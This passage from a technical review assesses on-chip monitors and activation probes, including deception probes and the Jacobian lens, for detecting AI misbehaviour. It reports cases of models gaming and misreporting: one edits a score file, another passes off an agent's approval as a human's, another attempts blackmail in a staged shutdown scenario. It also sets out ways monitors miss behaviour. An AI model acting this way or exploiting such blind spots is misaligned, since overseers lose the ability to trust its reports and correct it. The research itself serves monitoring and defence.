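They then used a formula to scale this figure up to represent chips for bigger networks. The monitor's absolute size is more informative. The classifier takes up 0.043 square millimetres, and the counters take up between 0.037 and 0.217 square millimetres, depending on the network.

The 10% slowdown is more doubtful. BARE-AI's running times without monitoring match those in the SAMURAI paper, which used software counters and had no chip layout. Processing is also very slow, with AlexNet taking 0.62 seconds per input. The percentage may therefore be a poor guide to how much a monitoring circuit would slow a modern accelerator.

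Another important test, which the team leaves to future work, is whether harmless changes in the input would set off the alarm. This would matter more for a language model than for a camera that always points at a road. A model whose clean profile came from English conversation might produce quite different statistics when a user asks it to write code or translate Korean.

### A test with a stricter false-alarm limit

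A different group designed *TERMon* to detect both corrupted weights and altered inputs, so it offers an independent comparison. It monitors eight numbers, including the average brightness of the input image, the largest activation in one layer and the network's confidence in its answer. The designers used 50,000 clean images to work out the normal range of each number for each of the ten image classes the network can recognise. TERMon flags an input if any number falls outside its range. The designers set the ranges to produce false alarms on about 1% of clean inputs.

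TERMon's results on corrupted weights broadly support BARE-AI's. In tests with standard 32-bit weights, it flagged an average of 88.1% of inputs when the corruption had seriously damaged the network, with individual cases ranging from 66.5% to 100%. Because it responded to changes in the network's behaviour rather than to the flipped bits themselves, it flagged only about 1% of inputs when the flips had no real effect on accuracy, the same as for a clean network.

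TERMon did far worse on altered images. It flagged 16.1% of the images that had fooled the network in one standard attack and 1.3% in another, barely above its false-alarm rate. Neither attack was designed to avoid detection. SAMURAI's 97% came from a different attack, with different measurements and no stated false-alarm rate, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. But TERMon's result is a reason not to assume that SAMURAI would still catch most altered inputs if false alarms were limited to 1%.

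One TERMon experiment used only the entropy of the network's output to distinguish clean images from images in an unfamiliar dataset. The AUROC, which averages performance across all false-alarm rates, was a respectable 0.836, but at a 1% false-alarm rate this measurement caught only 2.8% of the unfamiliar images. Any monitor of this kind could similarly have a good AUROC but miss nearly everything at the low false-alarm rate an operator would need.

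The designers also found that using more measurements can make detection worse. A reference detector that combined the eight numbers into a single score caught 66.4% of heavily corrupted inputs. When it used 128 averages from one of the network's layers instead, it caught 1.3%, because most of the averages hardly changed and obscured the few that did.

TERMon's decision circuit runs on a real chip, unlike BARE-AI's. But software on an ordinary processor calculates the eight numbers, and the network has only about 600,000 parameters.

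### What carries over to monitoring behaviour

The hardware techniques transfer best to monitoring AI behaviour. A counter can update statistics such as the mean, the maximum and the number of zeros as values pass through the chip, without storing the activations. The classifier can also be tiny. In a related use, *IMS* (2026) describes a small hardware neural network that monitors the connections between parts of a chip for messages that violate the communication rules. It detects violations with 98.7% accuracy and adds at most 3% to the delay.

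Speed is unlikely to be a problem for the final decision. TERMon's circuit takes two clock cycles, or about 15 nanoseconds at its top speed of 136 megahertz. BARE-AI estimates that its monitor would take about six cycles. A language model that spends 250 microseconds on each layer would leave plenty of time for either. BARE-AI's monitor also needs only a few kilobytes of memory, which makes it easier to protect than the model's weights.

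Moving the counters to a data-centre GPU would take more work, because the hardware would have to merge partial statistics from many cores, and sometimes several chips, before classifying them. Batching is also a problem, because BARE-AI's formulas average over all the inputs the chip processes together. Averaging works for detecting corrupted weights, which affect every input. But if 200 users share a batch and the model misbehaves for one of them, that user's activations make up only 1/200 of the average, so a behavioural monitor would need separate statistics for each request.

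A monitor for corrupted weights can also collect evidence for longer than a monitor for harmful actions, because the corruption lasts until someone reloads the model, while a harmful action may be over after a few hundred tokens.

The largest gap is that these statistics may not distinguish harmful behaviour from harmless behaviour. A model writing malware can have intact weights and may be reading ordinary text, so its activations could have the same average, spread and sparsity as those of a model writing a harmless program. None of these experiments compared the two cases. An unusual but innocent request might well produce more abnormal statistics than a harmful one.

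There is also a mathematical reason to expect trouble. Llama-3-70B produces 80 × 8,192 = 655,360 layer-output values for each token. Nine statistics per layer would reduce these to 720 numbers. Most of the nine ignore which position in the vector each value occupies, although the position may carry the meaning. Take two short activation vectors:

a = (3, 1, 0, 0)
b = (0, 0, 1, 3)

Vectors a and b both have a mean of 1, the same variance and entropy, two zeros and an energy of 10. BARE-AI's counters could barely distinguish them, if at all, even though they point in completely different directions. Cosine drift takes position into account, but it measures only the distance from a reference. If the clean profile were (1, 1, 1, 1), a and b would be equally far from it. A classifier that summed the four values with weights 1, 0, 0 and −1 would score a at 3 and b at −3.

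## Reading behaviour from activations with probes

A linear probe is a weighted sum like the one that separated the two activation vectors above. Developers set its weights using examples of the behaviour they want to detect. Google DeepMind already runs probes in software to catch misuse of its Gemini models.

### Building a probe

A developer starts with two sets of text, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not, and runs both through the model. At a chosen layer, the developer saves the activation vector h for each token, with a label of 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. The probe turns a vector into a score between 0 and 1:

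s = σ(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each value in h, and w·h is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. The number b shifts this total up or down, and the function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If b is 0, the two vectors in the earlier example, which had totals of 3 and −3, would score 0.95 and 0.05.

Training adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The usual measure of error is −log(s) for a harmful example and −log(1 − s) for a harmless one, which penalises confident mistakes most. The main model's weights do not change.

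Developers usually know whether a whole text is harmful, but not which tokens make it so. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) therefore gives every token in a response the label of the whole response. These labels are noisy because most tokens in a harmful response are harmless. The alternative is to combine the token scores, then train the probe on the combined score.

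Examples of the behaviour may also be scarce, especially if a model misbehaves only when it expects not to be caught. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to recognise spam emails and dishonest answers using 1 to 10 positive examples. Using hundreds or thousands of negative examples, instead of an equally small number, raised the average AUROC by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. This benefit almost disappeared with 50 to 150 positive examples.

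They also asked a language model to write extra spam. Doubling the positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, apparently because the probes learned the style of the model that wrote the examples. Spam is a simple concept for a modern language model, so a handful of examples may not be enough for a new kind of misbehaviour.

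### From token scores to one decision

A probe can score every token, but the monitor has to decide about a whole request. Developers have several ways of combining the scores:

- The mean gives every token equal weight.
- The maximum uses only the highest-scoring token.
- A moving average updates a running score at each token, for example by taking half of the old score and half of the new one. The monitor then uses the highest value that the running score reaches.
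- A windowed mean averages each run of, say, 10 consecutive tokens and uses the highest average.
- An attention probe learns a second list of weights, q, which determines how much each token counts. A token's share of the average is proportional to e^(q·h).

The choice matters most when a long input contains a short harmful passage. Suppose each harmless token has a total of −1 (before applying σ), each harmful token 5, and the monitor raises an alarm if the combined total is above 0. Suppose also that the attention probe gives a token with a total of 5 fifty times as much weight as any other.

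| Rule | 20 harmful tokens in a row among 100 | 20 harmful tokens in a row among 10,000 | 10,000 harmless tokens, one of which scores 5 by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| Maximum | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Moving average | 5.00 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| Windowed mean | 5.00 | 5.00 | −0.40 |
| Attention | 4.56 | −0.45 | −0.97 |

Every rule detects the harmful passage in the short input. In the long input, the mean and attention rules miss it because there are so many harmless tokens. Even with attention, 9,980 tokens with a small weight outweigh 20 tokens with a large one. The maximum and the moving average detect the passage at any length, but a single mistake triggers them, and a longer input offers more chances for a mistake. The windowed mean gets all three cases right, partly because the harmful tokens in this example are next to each other. It could miss a harmful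 request that a user spreads over a long conversation.

### The cost of a linear probe

A linear probe for a model with 8,192-value vectors needs 8,192 multiplications per token. A dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, needs about one multiplication per weight, or 70 billion for a 70-billion-parameter model:

8,192 ÷ 70,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00000012

The probe therefore adds roughly one part in ten million to the arithmetic. It needs so little computation because it reuses activations that the main model has already computed in processing the text. A second language model would have to process the same text itself, which could double the total computation if it were as large as the first.

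### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

The most detailed account of probes built for a commercial model comes from Google DeepMind. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The task is hard because security professionals and students ask similar questions for good reasons. For example, a request to explain how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 is harmless, but it uses many of the same words as a request for help with an attack.

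All the probes read a single layer halfway through the model. The simplest were linear probes that used the mean or a moving average. The others passed each token's vector through a small neural network with two layers of 100 units, then used several attention "heads", each with its own learned weights. The group designed two new ways of combining tokens. MultiMax adds up the highest token score from each head. The windowed attention probe calculates an attention-weighted average over every run of 10 tokens and uses the highest.

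The training set contained about 3,200 examples, nearly all short. The group then tested the probes on attacks hidden at the start, at the end or near the end of very long prompts full of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Classifier | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks | Weighted error |
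|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.35% |
| Windowed attention probe | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
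| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

The weighted error combines the results of nine tests and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. A monitor at a company like Google checks far more ordinary requests than attacks, so even a low false-alarm rate would affect many users.

These results follow the same pattern as the worked example. The mean probe missed almost every long attack, and the attention probe missed most of them. The moving-average probe caught nearly all of them but flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The windowed attention probe avoided most errors of both kinds, even though its training data contained no long prompts.

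Training on long prompts worked about as well but was 22 times as expensive. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens do not fit in an accelerator's memory, so the group had to keep moving data in and out. They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests a program, to search about 2,500 probe designs. The best design resembled MultiMax and had a weighted error of 2.53%, close to that of the windowed attention probe.

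The probe's design affected its error far more than the random starting point used in training. The group trained each design 100 times from different starting points. Choosing the one that did best on a validation set typically reduced the error by 0.3 percentage points, whereas switching from the linear mean probe to the best design reduced it by almost 4 points.

The windowed attention probe made slightly more errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the same requests, but it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. It beat the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had a weighted error of 3.71%. Consulting Flash on the 8% of requests about which the probe was least certain gave a lower error than either classifier alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. The probe's clearest weakness was attacks that developed over several turns. It missed about twice as many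 of these as Flash did, and the training set had only 41 of them.

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini for its users. This is good evidence that probes can work at commercial scale, but for a narrower job than an on-chip monitor would have. The probes in the study read the user's request, not the model's response, and the group did not test whether a probe could raise an alarm partway through a response. The probes were also meant to detect misuse by people, and a model pursuing a harmful aim of its own might never receive a request that such a probe would recognise.

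### Spending more computation on hard cases

Most requests are plainly harmless, so an elaborate probe wastes most of its effort. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) propose a probe that starts with a linear score and adds more complicated terms only if the score is inconclusive. If z is the average of the activation vectors in a prompt, the total is:

P(z) = b + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ

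The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. The terms with k = 2 depend on products of two activations, those with k = 3 on products of three, and so on up to k = 5. Each uₖᵣ is a learned list of weights, and λₖᵣ sets how much it contributes. The group used 64 such lists for each value of k.

Products of activations can capture patterns that a weighted sum cannot. For example, a model might have two activations that are each either 1 or −1, and behave harmfully only when they match. No weighted sum of the two separates the harmful cases from the harmless ones, but their product does, because it is 1 when they match and −1 when they differ.

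After adding each set of terms, the probe converts the total to a score and stops if the score is close enough to 0 or 1. With a cut-off of 0.1, the probe stops after the linear term if a prompt scores 0.97, but goes on to the pairs if it scores 0.6. To make early stopping reliable, the group trained the terms in order and froze each set before training the next. When they trained all the terms together, the probe performed poorly if it used only the earlier terms.

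Oldfield and colleagues tested the probe on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many written to get past safeguards. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only if the probe catches most harmful prompts and most of its alarms are correct.

| Model | Linear probe, F1 | Full polynomial probe, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.86 |
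| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.48 |

The extra terms raised the F1 score by no more than 1.35 points. They helped more with certain kinds of harm, raising accuracy on Gemma by almost 10 percentage points for requests involving private information or social stereotypes. Stopping early often worked about as well as running the full probe, and used, on average, only slightly more weights than the linear probe.

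The probes performed worse on other collections of prompts. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, only 33% of the linear probe's alarms and 44% of the polynomial probe's were correct. This is partly because people disagree about what counts as harmful. For example, ToxicChat classes a request for bikini wallpapers as harmless, but the polynomial probe flagged it. A chip that throttled a model based on such a probe would enforce the standards of whoever labelled the training data.

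Early stopping would also save less on a chip than in software, because a circuit has to be large enough for the hardest case. The extra multipliers would take up space even if they were usually idle, though stopping early would still save energy. Because the probe averages the activations first, it would probably miss short passages in long inputs, as averaging did on Gemini.

### Sparse autoencoders

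A probe on raw activations gives a score without a reason. Sparse autoencoders might supply one by first rewriting the activations in terms that people can understand:

z = f(W·h + c)

The matrix W expands the activation vector into a much longer list of features, and the function f sets most of them to zero. One autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B turns 4,096 activations into 131,072 features. Ideally each feature corresponds to one concept, such as computer code or a threat, so an operator could see which concepts set off an alarm.

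A developer can then train a linear probe on the features rather than the activations. Tyagi and Heimersheim keep the 1,024 features whose average values differ most between positive and negative examples. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead adds a training penalty that pushes most of the probe's weights to zero.

The evidence so far suggests that using sparse autoencoder features instead of raw activations makes detection worse. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to recognise malicious prompts, including jailbreaks and instructions hidden in documents that an AI agent reads. He used 18 datasets totalling 105,000 prompts and tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes on raw activations had an AUROC of 0.912, compared with 0.838 for probes on sparse autoencoder features. The two probes read different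 layers, but this is unlikely to explain the gap, because raw activations from the autoencoder's layer worked about as well as those from the layer Fomin chose. He also cites a 2025 comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues, in which sparse autoencoder probes did worse in 98% of settings across 113 tasks.

The features did help Fomin find out what the probes had learned. Between 28% and 44% of the most influential features were shortcuts, meaning their usefulness depended on which datasets were in the training set. Some datasets contained only malicious or only harmless examples, so a probe could do well by recognising the formatting of an office email and classifying it as safe.

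Raw activations have the same problem. When Fomin tested the raw probe the usual way, on unseen prompts from the datasets it was trained on, its AUROC was 0.996 instead of 0.912. Across four models, this method overstated the AUROC by 8 to 16.5 percentage points, and standard corrections did not close the gap. Near-perfect probe results therefore mean little unless the test data come from a different source than the training data.

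### Rules over concepts

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) makes alarms easier to explain without using a sparse autoencoder. It trains a detector for 23 concepts chosen in advance, called cognitive elements, such as making a threat, posing as a human, asking for payment details and discussing tax. An operator then writes rules that combine them. For example, the rule for racist content requires that the model is creating content, that the topic is ethnicity, and that the model is either making threats or spreading hate speech. A history question about an ethnic group would match only part of the rule.

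To train the detector, the group used GPT-4.1 to write sentences that illustrate each concept. They then told the monitored model to think about the concept and recorded its activations while it rewrote the sentences. This gave a clearer signal than having the model read them. During a conversation, a small neural network estimates which concepts are present at each token, and the system raises an alarm once the concepts detected so far satisfy a rule.

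On Mistral-7B, GAVEL had an average AUROC of 0.99 across nine kinds of misuse, compared with 0.97 for a classifier trained directly on activations from each kind. The direct classifier flagged 7% of harmless conversations on related topics, and 35% for phishing, while GAVEL's average false alarm rate rounded to zero. GAVEL also worked almost as well in Spanish and Mandarin, although its training sentences were in English.

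However, GPT-4.1 wrote both the training sentences and the test conversations. GAVEL flagged 0.8% of the conversations in one outside collection and 8.8% in another, even though both collections were supposed to be harmless. The comparison also does not show whether GAVEL would beat a well-designed probe like Google's, because the group did not test one.

The rules can be too broad. The one for election propaganda requires only that the model is creating content and that the topic is electoral politics, so a school essay on voting systems might set it off. Long tasks could also cause false alarms. In the experiments, the system usually kept concepts in memory for the whole conversation, which lasted 7 to 18 exchanges. An AI agent may work through hundreds of thousands of tokens, and could easily mention a payment in one place and someone's address in another without doing anything wrong.

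Separating concepts from rules would suit a chip with permanent circuits but changeable settings. The detector outputs only 23 bits, and a rule that combines them takes very little memory, so an operator could add a rule without replacing the detector. The detector takes up about 150 megabytes, much more than a linear probe. In software, it added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 milliseconds the model needed for each token. It has to be retrained for each new model, although the training sentences can be reused because they are only text.

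### What a probe circuit would need

A hardware probe would need memory for its weights, a row of multipliers with an adder, and a buffer for the running score of each request. The table gives estimates for the first two for a 70-billion-parameter model with 8,192-value vectors, assuming the probe runs on every token and stores each weight in 2 bytes.

| Probe | Multiplications per token | Share of the main model's arithmetic | Memory for weights |
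|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 8,192 | 1 part in 8.5 million | 16 KB |
| Attention, as in the Gemini study, with 10 heads | 831,200 | 1 part in 84,000 | 1.7 MB |
| Fifth-order polynomial | 2.1 million | 1 part in 33,000 | 4.2 MB |
| Sparse autoencoder, 1,024 features | 8.4 million | 1 part in 8,300 | 17 MB |
| Sparse autoencoder, all 131,072 features | 1.1 billion | 1 part in 65 | 2.1 GB |

All but the last add less than 0.02% to the arithmetic. A full sparse autoencoder would probably have to keep its weights in the accelerator's main memory, where they would be harder to protect from the software being monitored. Computing only the features the probe uses avoids this, but some autoencoders keep only the largest features for each token, and finding the largest requires computing them all.

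A linear probe would need few multipliers. In the earlier example of 200 users sharing a chip, each layer takes 250 microseconds and produces 200 vectors, which the probe would need about 1.6 million multiplications to process. Seven multipliers running at 1 gigahertz could finish before the next layer's output arrived. The attention probe would need about 670 multipliers. Prefill would produce vectors much faster, so the circuit would need either more multipliers or a queue to hold the vectors.

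The buffer can also be small. A mean requires only a running sum and a count, and a maximum requires one number. An attention probe might seem to need every earlier token, since each new one changes the share of all the others, but Kramár and colleagues show that it can update its average as it goes:

new average = old average + β × (new value − old average)

Here β is the new token's share of all the attention weight so far. Each head needs to store only its current average and the total weight. With 10 heads and 4 bytes per number, this takes 80 bytes per request, or 16 KB for 200 users. A windowed probe also needs to store the last 10 tokens, which raises the total to about 160 KB.

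Choosing what to connect to the circuit may be harder than building it. Fomin found that no single layer and token position worked best for every kind of attack, so a probe wired permanently to one layer could be poorly placed for some attacks. A circuit that could read any layer would be more flexible, but it would first have to find each layer's output in memory.

The published results come from software probes on a small number of models, and none of these groups reports having built a probe into silicon. The estimates above therefore cover only arithmetic and storage, not moving activations to the circuit or combining results from several chips. Nobody has measured how much accuracy a probe would lose when built into a chip.

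## What interpretability would still have to supply

Ma and Forzani make on-chip classification depend on advances in interpretability, but they do not specify which advances. A classifier that could safely trigger a throttle would have to meet at least five requirements:

- The signal must reflect what the model intends, not just its topic. Ma and Forzani imply this by describing the threat as a model whose intent nobody can reliably verify.
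- A classifier trained on staged misbehaviour must also recognise real misbehaviour. This is an inference, because developers have few real examples to train on.
- It must keep working after a developer fine-tunes or compresses the model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tests this directly.
- It must transfer to new models, or be cheap to rebuild for each one. This is also an inference, because a chip outlives many models.
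- Operators must have grounds for trusting it when it raises no alarm. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, acknowledge this problem in their own method.

### Intent and topic

A probe can detect many cyberattack requests by recognising their subject matter. That is not enough to stop a misaligned model, because a model that fixes a security hole may process very similar text to one that plants a new hole.

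Deception probes are the most direct attempt to detect intent. In an early example, *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to make statements while pretending to be either an honest or a dishonest person, and used those instructions as labels to train a probe. They then tested the probe in scenarios where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. The group still considered this too weak to be a robust defence.

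Labels of this kind record what the researchers told the model to do. The probe may have learned to recognise a model playing a dishonest character or stating something false, rather than one deceiving someone for its own reasons.

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes to distinguish deceptive from honest arguments about factual questions. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters. They reached 70–80% accuracy on models with more than 7 billion, and over 90% on versions trained to reason step by step. The researchers also repeatedly trained a probe, deleted the direction it used from the activations and trained another on what remained. They found between 20 and almost 100 separate directions that a probe could use to detect deception, depending on the model.

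The model may store the same information many times over. Alternatively, the deceptive examples in the training data may differ from the honest ones in several ways, such as tone, confidence and factual error, any of which is enough to tell them apart. A probe built into a chip would rely on one combination of these cues, and nobody knows which of them would be present in a deception the model planned itself.

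Gurnee and colleagues, a team at Anthropic, use a method that needs no labelled examples of deception. Their Jacobian lens translates activations into words. For each layer, they measure how a small change in the activations h would affect the last layer's activations at the same token or later ones, and average the result over 1,000 ordinary texts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

They then multiply an activation vector by J and pass the result through the model's normal output step:

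scores = softmax(W · norm(J·h))

Here norm rescales the vector, W is the matrix that the model uses to score every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top tokens are those that the activation makes the model more likely to say at some point, even if it never does. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of asking a model how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has. The lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, the answer changed from 8 to 6, so the model was using the pattern to work out its answer.

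The team tried the lens on a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. When someone asked the model for a routine credit-card number checker, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the first word of the reply. On a clean version of the model, it showed "code" and "request". Tests on 40 ordinary coding prompts gave the same pattern. The requests had nothing to do with deception, so their topic cannot explain the words the lens showed for the cheating model.

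However, the words also appeared in an earlier version of the model, which had been trained on documents about cheating but had not yet gone through the training that taught it to cheat, so they may partly reflect the model's knowledge of cheating. In another model, trained to conceal a goal of pleasing biased graders, "reward" and "bias" appeared even when the question was 17 times 23. A signal that is always present could help a developer screen a model before release, but a chip cannot use it to time throttling or shutdown.

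Similar words also turned up in very different situations:

| Situation | What the model did | Words from the lens |
|---|---|---|
| It could not find a real software bug | Decided to plant one and report it as a discovery | panic, fake |
| An auditor gave it fabricated search results | Recognised them as a trick and ignored them | fake, injection, fraud |
| Researchers put it in a staged blackmail scenario | Recognised the scenario as artificial | fake, fictional |
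| A tool returned a wrong value | Substituted the right value without saying so | hiding, secret |

A circuit that raised an alarm at the concept "fake" would do so both when a model was committing fraud and when it had spotted an attack. To distinguish the two cases, the monitor would need information about who was faking what. Gurnee and colleagues note that the lens produces a flat list of concepts and does not show how the model connects them.

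### Staged and real misbehaviour

Serious misbehaviour is rare, so developers get examples of it by instructing, training or tempting models to misbehave. A model may process these situations differently from real ones.

In the blackmail scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. As the model read them, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also signs that the model represented the situation as artificial. In 71% of runs, the model stated in its reasoning that this was a test, and it attempted blackmail in none of the 180 runs. Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the patterns for words such as "fictional" and "simulation". After that, the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

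A model that recognises a test may produce few examples of misbehaviour for training a monitor. The examples it does produce may also include activity related to being tested. A probe could learn to rely on that activity, and might then miss the same behaviour in a model that believed the situation was real. Nobody appears to have tested this directly, but Fomin's probes readily learned similar shortcuts from their training data.

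Some evidence comes from behaviour that nobody planted. During an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. In another case, the model had a second agent approve an action and presented the approval as a human's, and the lens showed "fake" and "fraud". The team builds the lens from ordinary text, so it does not depend on a staged training set. But these are individual cases from an audit, so they do not establish how often the same words appear during honest work.

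A monitor's false-alarm rate can rise even when it is moved from one set of staged tasks to another. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) set thresholds for a 10% false-alarm rate on an agent benchmark, but got 18.7–20% on different tasks from the same benchmark. Real deployments would probably differ from the original tasks more than these did.

### After a model update

Developers often change a model after its release. They may quantise it, storing its numbers with fewer bits to save memory, or fine-tune it by training it further on new examples. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

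Duan trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then left the probes unchanged while updating the models. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, and distinguished unsafe requests from similar safe ones. Testing 12 kinds of update, six layers and five versions of each probe gave 2,520 usable comparisons.

| Update | Comparisons | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
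|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (three families) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the main weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA on a quantised model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation did little damage to the probes, but fine-tuning often did a lot. The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Across all updates, 57% of the comparisons for personal information showed a drop of at least 0.05, compared with 8% of those for unsafe requests and their safe lookalikes.

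As in the TERMon tests, AUROC shows only part of the problem. For the probes for high-stakes situations, the median loss in AUROC was only 0.014, but the median loss in detection at a 1% false-alarm rate was 11.7 percentage points. A stale probe still produces scores, so an operator would not notice these losses without retesting the probe.

Fine-tuning mostly moved the signal without destroying it. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. As an extreme example, suppose harmful text produces the activations (2, 0), harmless text produces (0, 2), and the probe's weights are (1, 0). The probe scores harmful text at 2 and harmless text at 0. If fine-tuning swaps these activations, they still separate harmful from harmless text perfectly, but the old probe gets both wrong.

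This suggests a repair that needs no labelled data. Duan ran the same texts through the old and new models and fitted a matrix that converts the new activations into the old form, so the old probe could read them. In a separate set of 216 comparisons, this method repaired all 111 probes that needed it. The standard was lenient, because a repair counted if it recovered half the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70. Still, the probes for personal information and harmful requests returned almost exactly to their original performance.

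The repair would suit a chip well. For a linear probe with weights w, the conversion can be done in advance:

w·(A·h) = (Aᵀw)·h

A developer could compute the new weights Aᵀw elsewhere and load them into the existing circuit. The table of weights would be no larger. In the example above, the weights would change from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

A chip that checks a model's hash could therefore let a quantised model keep its existing probe after a quick test, but block a fine-tuned model until someone had signed new weights. Duan studied only small models and did not test deception probes, so it is unclear whether a signal for intent would survive updates as well as a signal for harmful requests.

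### From one model to the next

A new model may differ from the old one in its number of layers, vector length and vocabulary. A probe for Llama-3-70B, for example, has twice as many weights as one for Llama-3.1-8B, so neither probe would fit the other model. Duan's repair assumes that the architecture stays the same. He also cautions that two models are too few to show that his findings generalise.

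The method of building a monitor is more likely to carry over to a new model than the monitor itself. A developer can run the same labelled texts through each new model and train a new probe, as GAVEL does with its training sentences. The developer still has to check how well each new probe works. When Boxo and colleagues used one method on a range of models, accuracy ranged from chance to over 90%.

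The Jacobian lens may be easier to carry over from one model to another because its output is words. An operator could keep a single list of warning words and calculate a new lens for each model. Each lens needs one matrix per layer and no labelled data. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed their main results on three Claude models. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues) includes a partial replication by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind on an open-weight model. But the Anthropic team does not know whether the lens would find as much in smaller models.

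The memory required would depend on how the monitor used the lens. For 8,192-value vectors stored at 2 bytes per value, a full lens matrix takes up about 134 MB per layer. Scoring one chosen word requires only a single list of weights, like a linear probe, so 30 words would need about 0.5 MB per layer. This shortcut gives each word's strength but not its rank among all the others, and the team used rank in most of its detection tests.

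Even with a word list, developers would have to test each new model to set its thresholds, because different models might use "fake" in different circumstances. Chips stay in use for years, so developers might have to repeat this work for many models on the same hardware.

### Grounds for trusting silence

People can rely to some extent on a smoke detector's silence because most dangerous fires produce smoke. An on-chip monitor would need a similar link between the harm and the signal it measures. Otherwise, it could stay silent merely because the misbehaviour took a form it does not detect.

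Gurnee and colleagues provide the best evidence so far on what a monitor might miss. They use "J-space" to mean the part of a model's activity that the lens can describe with a small number of words, usually no more than 25 at a time. J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

The team split the patterns for various concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, then used each to change what the model reported thinking about. The inside part held only 6–7% of the variation but succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part. The earlier figure therefore does not mean that the other 90% contains nine times as many hidden plans.

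The J-space seems to matter most for tasks that require combining information flexibly. With it suppressed, the model still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage, but it lost almost all its ability to reason in several steps. A monitor that reads the J-space therefore has a reasonable chance of detecting a new plan that the model has to work out.

A monitor that reads the J-space could miss behaviour that has become routine. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named the language as French, but when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish, because it had a second way of using the information that did not go through the J-space. Dehaene and colleagues also describe a model that counts the characters in a line to determine when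 to start a new one, but the count enters the J-space only if a task explicitly calls for it.

Gurnee and colleagues raise the possibility that a model that had learned through long training to insert weaknesses into code might do so automatically, and they do not claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient. They also note that a concept without a single-token name may not show up clearly; "prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and the researchers cannot make sense of some later ones.

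The model trained to cheat at coding shows why a lack of warnings should be interpreted carefully. On prompts unrelated to code, the lens showed no warning words in any version of the model. Safety training later weakened the signal on coding prompts, and the model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved in longer coding tasks. An operator who checked only ordinary conversations would have seen no warnings and no misbehaviour.

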